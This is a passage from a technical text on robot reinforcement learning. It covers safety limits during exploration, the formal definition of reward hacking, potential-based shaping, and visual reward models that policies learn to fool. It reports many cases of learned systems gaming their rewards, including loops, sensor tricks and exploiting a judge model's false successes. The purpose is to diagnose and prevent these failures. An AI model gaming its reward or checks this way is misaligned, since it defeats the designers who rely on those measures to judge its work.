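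People also get tired, and their reaction times vary. If a supervisor needs half a second to notice a problem and take control, an arm moving at 25 cm/s travels 12.5 cm in that time. A supervisor standing close enough to see fine details may also be within the robot's reach, so protecting the equipment this way can endanger the supervisor.

AutoSERL steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path instead of relying on a person. Following this path gives some protection because the demonstrator keeps a safe distance from obstacles. The protection isn't guaranteed, since it assumes that the obstacles haven't moved since the demonstration and that the space between the arm and the path is clear.

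The robot loses this protection when AutoSERL switches off the guidance. The guidance is temporary because it could otherwise stop the robot from finding a better path than the demonstrated one.

### How a limit can lower the ceiling

Any safety limit shrinks the set of policies that the robot may use. If Π is the set of all policies that the network can represent and Π_d the subset with an expected cost of at most d, then

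max J(π) over Π_d ≤ max J(π) over Π

The loss is intentional if the best policy in Π is dangerous, but a limit on speed or force can also exclude harmless behaviour. In the barrier example, the arm needs at least 1.15 seconds to go from 5 cm of clearance to 0.5 cm, compared with 0.18 seconds at a constant 25 cm/s. At ten steps a second, the delay is about ten steps, which lowers the return from a later success by roughly a quarter when γ = 0.97. For a robot that repeats such a movement thousands of times a day, the delay may determine whether it can keep up with a person.

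Uncertainty shrinks the set further. During learning, the robot may use only policies it can already show to be safe, and the best safe policy may not be among them. Wendl and colleagues illustrate how a robot that collects data only where it expects a high reward may never gather the evidence needed to show that a better policy is safe. SOOPER's bonus for uncertain states and SBSRL's exploration requirement both address this problem by making the robot deliberately expand the set.

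Some safe policies remain out of reach even then. For example, a legged robot learning to jump across a gap is safe if it stands still or makes the full jump, but every jump of intermediate strength ends in the gap. If the robot moves from one safe policy to the next in small steps, it will never attempt the full jump. Vignola and colleagues' proof therefore guarantees a nearly optimal result only among policies that a continuous chain of safe policies connects to the starting point, with some margin to spare.

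Better prior knowledge can provide a starting point on the far side, for example through a demonstration of the full jump or a simulation accurate enough to show that the jump succeeds. Within the region that a robot can reach, the limits need not reduce performance much, as the SafeExplorer simulations showed.

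## Reward hacking with hand-written and sensor rewards

A robot can stay within its speed and force limits and still hack its reward, because training improves only what the reward measures, which may differ from what the designer wanted.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave an early statement of the problem using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If a designer rewards it for using bleach, because cleaning uses up bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law: a measure that normally tracks a goal often stops tracking it once people or machines optimise the measure.

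Amodei and colleagues argue that such failures have general causes and are not just mistakes by individual designers. Two of these causes matter particularly for robots. First, a robot can observe the world only through sensors, which capture part of it. Second, the reward comes from a physical device, such as a switch or a computer, which the robot's actions may affect.

### When a reward is hackable

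In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. The true reward measures what the designer cares about, and the proxy reward is the one used in training. The two are hackable if the robot has two possible policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

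Suppose a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms then scores higher on the proxy than another while being worth less to the owner.

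Even this proxy becomes hackable if the policy can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a lower proxy return, 0.9, but a higher true return, 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the robot may use any stochastic policy (one that chooses actions with some randomness), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The expected return is a sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action, so each reward function defines a direction in which changes in behaviour raise the return. If the two directions differ at all, some small change in behaviour raises one return and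 lowers the other, and a stochastic policy can make that change.

It does not help to consider only policies that score near the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But for a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists unless the policies all behave alike.

The definition is very strict, which makes the result less alarming. A proxy counts as hackable even if the two policies differ by a tiny amount, or if training would never find them. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour that is excellent by the true reward but scores badly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their proofs cover only finite numbers of states and actions.

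The memory card task shows that a reward can be hackable without being hacked. Because of discounting, a policy that takes four seconds and fails half the time scores higher than one that always succeeds in eight. If the designer cares only about the success rate, switching to the faster policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. The reward is therefore hackable in this sense, even though the robot receives it only for success. In practice, Luo and colleagues trained a policy that was both fast and reliable, so the reward was not hacked.

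### Telling a hack from other failures

The reward curve alone cannot reveal a hack, because a successful hack looks like successful learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends logging real measures of the task separately from the reward. Comparing the two helps to separate several problems:

| Problem | Reward during training | Separate measure of the task |
|---|---|---|
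| The robot fails to learn | stays low | stays low |
| The policy is clumsy | rises, then levels off | rises with the reward |
| The policy hacks the reward | rises | stays flat or falls |
| The policy exploits a simulator's errors | rises in simulation | may look good in simulation, but the behaviour fails on hardware |

A robot that drags the memory card along the slot until it drops in is clumsy, but it does seat the card. The list *Specification gaming examples in AI* covers clear hacks and leaves out such merely suboptimal solutions. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that no objective test separates an unexpected improvement from a hack. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

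Ordinary faults can also look like reward hacking. The textbook suggests checking that the sensor readings are correct and that the robot carries out the action the policy chose. If a cable fault keeps the arm from carrying out half its commands, changing the reward won't help.

A simulated robot can exploit physics that does not exist in the real world. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A physical robot can exploit only real physics, but that includes effects the designer forgot about.

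### The robot that went back and forth

In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) tested Sarsa, a simple RL algorithm, on board a physical Lego robot. Sarsa learns a Q-function by the kind of update used for the memory card, and its target uses the action the robot actually takes next.

In one task, the robot earned reward for staying on a marked path. It could move forward, turn left or turn right, and was expected to drive forward and follow the bends. But it could also zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of movements. It learned to travel back and forth along the straight first part of the path and kept earning reward without ever reaching a bend.

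The reward measured whether the robot was on the path, but the designer wanted it to travel along it. A robot that followed every bend perfectly would have earned no more per step than one that stayed on the straight, so if a bend carried any risk of losing the path, going back and forth on the straight scored higher.

Rewarding the robot's position along the path would have fixed this, but its sensors were too limited to measure position. Instead, a reward was added for choosing to move forward, which made the backward zigzag less rewarding. This rewarded the command rather than actual progress, so a robot pushing against a wall could still earn the reward.

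Amodei and colleagues mention another physical case, involving a circuit rather than a robot. An evolutionary search program, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones, was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time. Instead it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The circuit used real signals, not a simulator error, but it depended on equipment that happened to be in the room.

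Most well-known examples of reward hacking come from games and simulations, but it may not be rare on physical robots. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented, and notes that researchers usually share such stories informally. An engineer who notices a hack can change the reward the same afternoon and never publish the mistake. Physical robots also practise much less than simulated ones, so they have fewer chances to find an obscure loophole.

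### Humanoid's drifting arms

Humanoid ran into a less clear-cut problem on its two-armed robots. The policy outputs two seconds of movement at a time, as a chunk of 60 actions at 30 actions a second. The robot normally carries out only the first six actions, which take 200 milliseconds, before it switches to a newer chunk.

The robot keeps moving while the policy computes that newer chunk. To avoid a jerk when the robot switches chunks, the program gives the policy the prefix, which is the part of the old chunk that the robot will carry out during the computation. During behaviour cloning, the policy learned to copy the prefix into the start of its new chunk and continue smoothly from there.

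RL undid this because the reward depended only on actions that the robot carried out. The robot never carried out the copied prefix, since it had already made those movements using the old chunk. Training therefore didn't penalize errors in the copy, and the policy began to give up smooth transitions for short-term reward.

The errors then fed on themselves:

1. The policy produces a new chunk that does not quite match its prefix.
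2. The program takes the next prefix from that chunk, so the policy receives an input slightly unlike those it learned from.
3. The unfamiliar input makes the next chunk less accurate.
4. The next prefix is then even less familiar.

As a result, joints not used for the task, such as those of the idle arm or the torso, slowly drifted. Later the movements began to oscillate, and eventually training broke down.

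Humanoid stopped the drift by adding a term to the training loss, the quantity that the program minimises:

L = L_policy + λ_V L_value + λ_prefix L_prefix

L_policy makes better-than-expected actions more likely, and L_value trains the value function. L_prefix measures how far the start of the new chunk departs from the prefix. The two λ values weight the terms they multiply. L_prefix applies to every chunk, whether or not the attempt succeeded, because the new chunk should always copy the prefix accurately. In the run without this term, the copying error rose and fell with the drift. Training remained stable when the term was included.

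Part of this fits the definition of reward hacking, because the designers wanted smooth movement as well as success, and the policy gave up smoothness for reward. But the arm's drift earned no reward, and the later oscillations led to a breakdown of training, which does not increase a proxy reward either. The drift is better described as an unconstrained output. The policy produced numbers that no part of the training objective controlled, and those numbers later became its input.

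Because the robot did not earn reward by waving its idle arm, the engineers could leave the reward unchanged and restore a requirement from behaviour cloning. If the waving had earned reward, they would have needed to change the reward.

### How shaping creates loops

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards that speed up learning, but these also create new ways to earn reward without finishing the task. In Humanoid's experience, policies often exploit rewards with many interacting terms.

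Suppose an engineer gives the memory card robot a reward of 0.1 for every centimetre the card moves towards the slot, nothing for moving away, and 1 for seating the card, which ends the episode. A robot that starts 5 cm away and seats the card earns 0.5 for the approach and 1 for success, or 1.5 in total without discounting.

If the robot instead moves the card forward and back by 1 cm on alternate steps, it makes 50 forward movements in a 100-step episode and earns 5.0. Discounting narrows the difference but does not reverse it. With γ = 0.97, moving back and forth is worth about 1.6, compared with about 0.8 for approaching quickly and succeeding at step 40.

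Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found such a loop in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

The same thing happens in video games. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the score includes points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues describe a trained policy that circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored on average 20% more than human players. The loop worked only because the targets reappeared and the lagoon gave the boat room to turn, so Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers have to examine the environment as well as the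 reward.

Any step that a robot can undo and repeat is equivalent to a reappearing target. A robot rewarded for each successful grasp can collect the reward again by dropping the object and picking it back up, and one rewarded for each door opened can do so by closing the door and reopening it.

### Shaping that cancels out

The back-and-forth loop earns reward because the robot gains it for moving toward the slot but loses none for moving away. If the robot also loses 0.1 for every centimetre it moves away from the slot, each loop earns no net reward.

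This is a simple case of potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in states that seem closer to success. Without discounting, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the robot goes from state A to B to C and back to A, the extra rewards are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

In a loop of any length, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the potentials cancel and the robot gains nothing from them by repeating the loop.

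Discounting requires a small change. Say Φ is 0 at the starting point and 0.1 one centimetre closer to the slot. Moving forward earns 0.1, and moving back one step later costs 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.097. Each loop then leaves a profit of 0.003. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the form that removes this profit:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving forward now earns 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.097. Moving back costs 0.1, or 0.097 after discounting, so the two cancel.

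Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards sum to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summing from t = 0 to T − 1

All the potentials between the first and last cancel. The designer sets Φ to zero when the episode ends, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, a robot that times out beside the slot keeps a bonus for being close.

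Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer does not know how the robot's actions change the state, no other form of shaping guarantees that the best policy under the shaped reward will also be best under the original one. Some other shaping rewards may be harmless on a particular task, but the designer would need to know more about that task to be sure.

The cancellation works even if Φ measures progress poorly. If the distance sensor is faulty, the robot may learn slowly, but it gains nothing over a full episode by causing false readings. However, this applies to the best policy, and not necessarily to the one that training finds in a few hours.

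Potential-based shaping also cannot fix a flawed main reward. In the Lego case, the main reward itself favoured going back and forth, and adding potentials would not have changed that. Some extra terms should not cancel out. For example, a penalty for excessive force or energy use should change which policy is best, because the designer really does want to limit them.

### What sparse rewards leave open

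A simpler way to avoid loops is to pay the robot only once, for success, and then end the episode. Humanoid uses a reward close to this:

R = r_success + α r_error

The first term is 1 for a completed task, such as picking up an object, and 0 otherwise. The second term, weighted by α, penalises recoverable mistakes that are easy to detect, such as a missed grasp. The company does not add a reward for speed, because discounting already favours early success. It also avoids shaping, because shaping would need separate experiments for each task and may require information that is hard to get outside a simulator, such as an object's exact position.

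Even a single penalty, if too large, can teach a robot not to try. Suppose a robot gets one try at a grasp, with a reward of 1 for success and −0.5 for a miss. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, so it would do better by never trying, which gives 0. At a 60% success rate, the expected reward is 0.4, so trying is better. Starting from a good cloned policy therefore reduces this risk.

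Sparse rewards leave fewer loopholes, but they slow learning and depend entirely on how the designer defines success. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. A better definition would also require the red block to be upright and directly on top of the blue one. A designer can easily miss one of these conditions, whether the robot earns the reward once or at every step.

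Sensor rewards have similar gaps. Suppose the memory card robot earns a reward of 1 when the force on its wrist passes 20 N, because seating a card normally takes that much force. Pressing on the motherboard beside the slot also produces 20 N. If this earns the reward 90% of the time and takes two seconds, its expected return is 0.9 × 0.97²⁰, or about 0.49. Inserting the card properly in four seconds with 95% reliability gives about 0.28.

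Testing the sensor on ordinary attempts might not reveal this problem, since a person demonstrating the task would rarely press beside the slot. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies a related case in which a simulated arm can tamper with its reward by holding its tip in a particular region, as if pressing a button. Random movement is very unlikely to reveal this, but a standard RL algorithm consistently discovered the hack when the arm's ordinary target happened to fall inside the region during one of the episodes.

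Amodei and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, combining several rewards, for example by taking the lowest. The memory card robot might have to reach both the right force and the right gripper depth. Pressing beside the slot would then earn a low reward, because the gripper would stop too high. But if the card slipped upwards in the gripper, both readings could look right while the card was only half seated, so extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons.

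They also suggest isolating the reward from the robot and capping how much it can receive. A success reward given only once is already capped, but a cap does not stop the imaginary cleaning robot from closing its eyes.

More accurate tests are often too slow to use as the reward, but engineers can apply them to a sample of episodes. For example, a person might boot the computer after some of the insertions that the sensor counted as successes. If 30% of those successes are false, checking nine at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false success. If 5% are false, a 95% chance requires 59 checks.

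One early round of checks is not enough, because a policy that passes it can still learn to hack the same reward later in training. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and true rewards first rose together, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

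## Reward hacking when a model judges success from camera images

For some tasks, no convenient sensor can measure success. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to drape a cloth over a box. For comparison, they tried a reward based only on the gripper's distance from a target position. The gripper moved straight to the target, but the cloth did not end up over the box. A camera can show the cloth, but a program then has to turn the image into a reward.

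### From classifier to reward

A success classifier takes an image and outputs the probability that the task is complete. HIL-SERL turns this probability into a yes or no and gives a reward of 1 for yes. Luo and colleagues train their classifiers on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and the classifiers are generally right on more than 95% of the evaluation data. If a classifier makes a particular kind of mistake, they collect extra examples of that situation.

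Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the reward:

r(s) = log p(success | s)

This gives −4.6 when p is 0.01, −0.7 when p is 0.5, and almost 0 when p is 0.99. If p rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, the reward also guides the robot there, much like reward shaping. Classifiers often jump from "failure" to "success", so the researchers also trained theirs on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, to smooth the transition.

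Even with 95% accuracy, the classifier could often reward failure. With 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a program that always answered "failure" would be right 83% of the time. At 95%, the classifier makes 60 mistakes in 1,200 images. If all 60 were false successes, it would reward 6% of the failed states. If the errors were also independent, almost every failed episode of 100 steps would earn a reward at least once.

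The model's errors tend to cluster because it gives similar outputs for similar images. Most failed episodes then receive no reward, but the policy can learn to produce the kind of images that the model mistakes for success.

### Why the policy finds the errors

A classifier's accuracy is an average over recorded images, but during practice the policy determines which images the classifier receives. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports success whenever the gripper hides the slot from the camera, and the slot is hidden this way in one of every 1,000 recorded images. The flaw lowers measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

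While practising, the robot will sooner or later cover the slot with its gripper, earn a reward of 1 and start to repeat the movements that led there. Eventually every episode may end this way. The classifier would then be wrong about every final image, although its accuracy on the recorded data would not have changed.

Missing a real success slows learning but, unlike a false success, gives the policy nothing to exploit. A useful test of a classifier therefore measures false successes in the states that a trained policy tends to reach.

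Singh and colleagues compared a fixed classifier with two remedies, and with both remedies together, on a real arm. Each success rate comes from ten trials:

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Active queries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

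HIL-SERL also uses a fixed classifier, yet its policies completed their tasks. This is probably because its demonstrations and corrections give the Q-function many real successes to learn from from the start, whereas Singh and colleagues used no demonstrations. The person supervising HIL-SERL can also notice when the robot receives a reward without completing the task.

### Labelling what the policy visits

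VICE (variational inverse control with events), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps training the classifier during practice. It uses the user's images of success as positive examples and every state the policy visits as a negative example.

This may seem self-defeating, because a good policy reaches real successes and VICE labels those as negatives too. A simplified version shows why it can still work. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, its ideal output is

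p(s) = d_user(s) / (d_user(s) + d_policy(s))

where each d measures how often state s appears in that set of examples. An image of the gripper covering the slot never appears among the user's examples, so its ideal output is 0 once the policy has visited it. A real success appears in both sets. If it is equally common in both, its output is 0.5, which is still far better than 0. VICE's full formula also takes into account how likely the policy was to choose each action.

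VICE needs no input from the user during practice, but it relies entirely on the initial images to define success. If there are too few, the classifier may fit incidental details. Singh and colleagues report that the original version typically needed around 50,000 success images for tasks with camera input, and millions of steps of practice, because it could not reuse old data. They adapted it to learn from stored steps, which cut practice to a few hours.

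As a remedy, the researchers had the program ask a person at fixed intervals whether an image really showed success. Each time, the program chose the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question, and it added the person's answer to the classifier's training data.

Singh and colleagues found that asking a person to label the images with the highest scores worked better than the common alternative of asking about those where the classifier is least certain. The classifier does not need to be accurate everywhere, because only a high-scoring image can be a false success that the policy learns to reproduce.

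For each task, the researchers supplied 80 images of success. With the combined method, the person then answered 25 questions in 90 minutes for the mug, 75 in about three hours for the book, and 50 in about four hours for the cloth, or one every two to five minutes. This takes less effort than supervising every movement, but someone still has to be available throughout, and a different task needs new images and answers.

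### One reward model for many tasks

A visual reward model takes the written instruction as input, so in principle it can judge tasks missing from its training data. It has to learn from failures as well as successes, but public robot recordings are mostly of successful demonstrations.

Lee and colleagues therefore made artificial failures for RoboReward. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. Without these failures, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on its five-point scale. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models they tested.

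They then used the larger model to train a real arm on two tasks. The arm started with a pretrained diffusion policy. An RL method called DSRL left that policy unchanged and learned which random numbers it should start from. Each reward source got 6,000 steps of practice, or at least 85 episodes, and each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
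|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward came close to the human reward on the drawer task. On the toy task, the human reward produced five more successes in 20 trials, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was clearly worse at judging the toy task.

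In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings correlated strongly with the success of the policies it trained (r = 0.83). They concluded that this accuracy is an effective guide to how well a reward model will work in RL. But they measured only how often the policies succeeded, which can hide changes in how the policies fail.

### A better ranking of failures

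In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model gives each video frame a progress score and a probability of success, and it also learns to pick the better of two attempts. This comparison lets it learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored, because a failed attempt should rank below a successful one whatever its exact score.

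Some training videos run partly in reverse, so that the model learns to lower its score when the robot undoes its progress. Other examples pair a successful video with the wrong instruction and label the progress as zero.

In a test on a real Franka arm, DSRL improved π0, a pretrained VLA. Robometer supplied the reward and ended each episode when it detected success, so a person only had to reset the scene. The success rate on the first task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With the smaller RoboReward model as judge, it reached 55%. On a second task, which had two stages, the success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward.

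Liang and colleagues traced much of the difference to false successes. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Each false success ended the episode early and rewarded the policy for the mistake, so the policy made that mistake more often.

### When the judge is the only teacher

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case. The robots began with random movements and learned without demonstrations, human corrections or any measure of true success. Their only reward came from a model that watched the video.

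At each time step, the model SOLE-R1 writes a short explanation of what has changed and then gives a progress score. It was trained on 1.2 million such explanations from about 41,000 videos. The videos included simulated attempts with random movements inserted, which gave the model examples of robots approaching an object and then missing or dropping it.

The team tested SOLE-R1 on 40 tasks, mostly in four simulation suites. Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as judge, on 7 with OpenAI's GPT-5, and on 5 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are general models from 2025, and newer ones may be better judges.

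The researchers separated two kinds of failure by comparing perceived success (the highest progress the judge reported in each episode, averaged over episodes) with true success. If both are low, the reward has failed to guide the robot. If perceived success is high but true success is low, the policy has learned behavior that the judge wrongly rates as successful.

Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were of the second kind. In a manual review of 100 attempts, the main problem in 42% of GPT-5's failures was that it detected a success that had not happened, compared with 9% of SOLE-R1's failures. A judge with this problem might score a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper close to an object as grasping it. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as the moment of contact, and gave the robot too little reward to learn from.

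Policies fooled SOLE-R1 much more often when its training data left out realistic failures (attempts with random movements) but kept videos running backwards. Removing the written explanations mainly made the reward flatter and noisier.

Six of the 40 tasks used real Franka arms: touching a toy strawberry, picking up a can, pushing it towards a cube, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, and inserting a pipe. The robot chose one action per second, kept its gripper at a fixed angle and, on most of the tasks, worked within a box no more than 20 cm along each side. A person reset the scene by hand.

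The team stopped SOLE-R1's training after two hours, or about 150 episodes at the average rate. They ran training three times in simulation, with different random seeds, but only once on each real task, where they typically tested the policy on ten episodes. A lucky early success could therefore greatly affect a real result. They counted an episode as a success if the robot met the goal at any point, even if it then dropped the can.

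Robometer did much worse in these tests than in those by Liang and colleagues. Robots trained with it almost never succeeded, except on some tasks in one simulation suite. The starting policies probably explain part of the difference. π0 already completed its task 20% of the time, so Robometer mainly had to recognise good attempts, whereas a robot that moves at random needs a reward that guides it towards its first success. Each team also tested its own model against competitors.

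### When success and failure rise together

Robometer's good results on real robots do not rule out reward hacking. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the HIL-SERL team) reports a case in which a policy became more successful but also made a particular mistake more often.

A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out and did not complete the task. They started from a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned it with PPO for 5,040 episodes per run. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the episode. In control runs, the reward came from the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

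Over five runs, training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. All five runs increased both. The researchers then tested the starting policy and three policies trained with each of these two rewards on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet matching the simulated one:

| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
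|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each real-robot figure comes from 120 trials. The gap in wrong-drawer failures between the Robometer policies and the control policies was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The rise in success from 10.8% to 17.5% could be due to chance.

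These trials show that a mistake learned in simulation carried over to a real cabinet. They do not show a robot learning the mistake on hardware, because no policy was trained on the real robot.

How much the habit matters depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer. Suppose each success earns 1 point and each wrong-drawer failure loses 1. In simulation, the starting policy then scores about 3 points per 100 attempts. After training on Robometer, it scores about 2, even though it succeeds more often. After training on the simulator's measurement, it scores about 15.

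### Why both standard checks passed

Before trusting a visual reward model, engineers commonly check that it scores successes higher than failures and that the policy's true success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks, and logging a separate measure of success would not have revealed the problem either, because that measure also rose.

For the first check, *CriticHack* used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

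But there were 424 failures, and only 72 of them involved the wrong drawer. Against the other 352, where the robot mostly achieved little, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914. Against the wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.539. The overall figure is the weighted average:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The easy cases hid the difficult ones.

The researchers also rescored attempts under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer distinguishes between kinds of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. Robometer detected that a drawer had opened, but which drawer the instruction named had little effect on the score.

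### How training raises both outcomes

A simple model explains why the second check passed as well. PPO and similar methods limit how far each update can move the policy. An idealised version maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy:

E[r] − β KL(new policy, old policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β allows larger changes.

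Suppose an attempt can have only a few outcomes. Outcome i has old probability qᵢ, new probability pᵢ and score rᵢ. The objective becomes

Σ pᵢ rᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), with Σ pᵢ = 1

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to pᵢ, which is rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β, must therefore be the same for every outcome. It follows that ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals rᵢ/β plus a constant, so

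pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

Here is an example with invented scores and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Old probability | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Old probability × exp | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.69 | 31% |
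| Opens the upper drawer | 14% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Any other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 46% |

The reward correctly ranks opening the middle drawer above opening the upper one. But both become more common, replacing attempts in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough, because those attempts score much lower than either.

When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

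pᵢ ≈ qᵢ [1 + (rᵢ − r̄)/β]

where r̄ is the average score of the starting policy. An outcome then becomes more common if its score is above that average. In the example the average is about 0.35, so opening the upper drawer becomes more common with a score of 0.65.

If the wrong drawer scores higher than the right one, success can rise at first and fall later. With the two scores swapped, the upper drawer, which is the wrong one, gets 0.70 and the middle drawer gets 0.65. At β = 0.5, success still rises from 17% to 28%. At β = 0.02, the upper drawer accounts for 91% of attempts and success falls to 9%.

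*CriticHack* reports this collapse in a separate experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sets of random numbers for the diffusion policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

The formula is less exact when training changes the whole network, because the policy can then learn movements it never made before. For the main drawer experiment, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. The measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

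### A check before training

The simplified formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so an engineer can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy, which took between 120 and 512 attempts in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

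On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt. These failures scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the check predicted that they would become more common.

The right comparison can differ between tasks. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube largely by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. The researchers therefore compared the scores for those two outcomes. In one arrangement, Robometer gave 0.67 for stacking the wrong cube and 0.55 for stacking the right one. As predicted, training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the comparison predicted no increase, and training reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero.

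The check's predictions were correct in all nine of the team's studies, and the team recorded seven of them before training. All nine studies used these two tasks, so the check still needs testing on others.

The check can work on a real scene without a simulator, because a person can label the videos. On videos of the real robot's starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have raised a warning. The 0.59 average comes from only ten failures.

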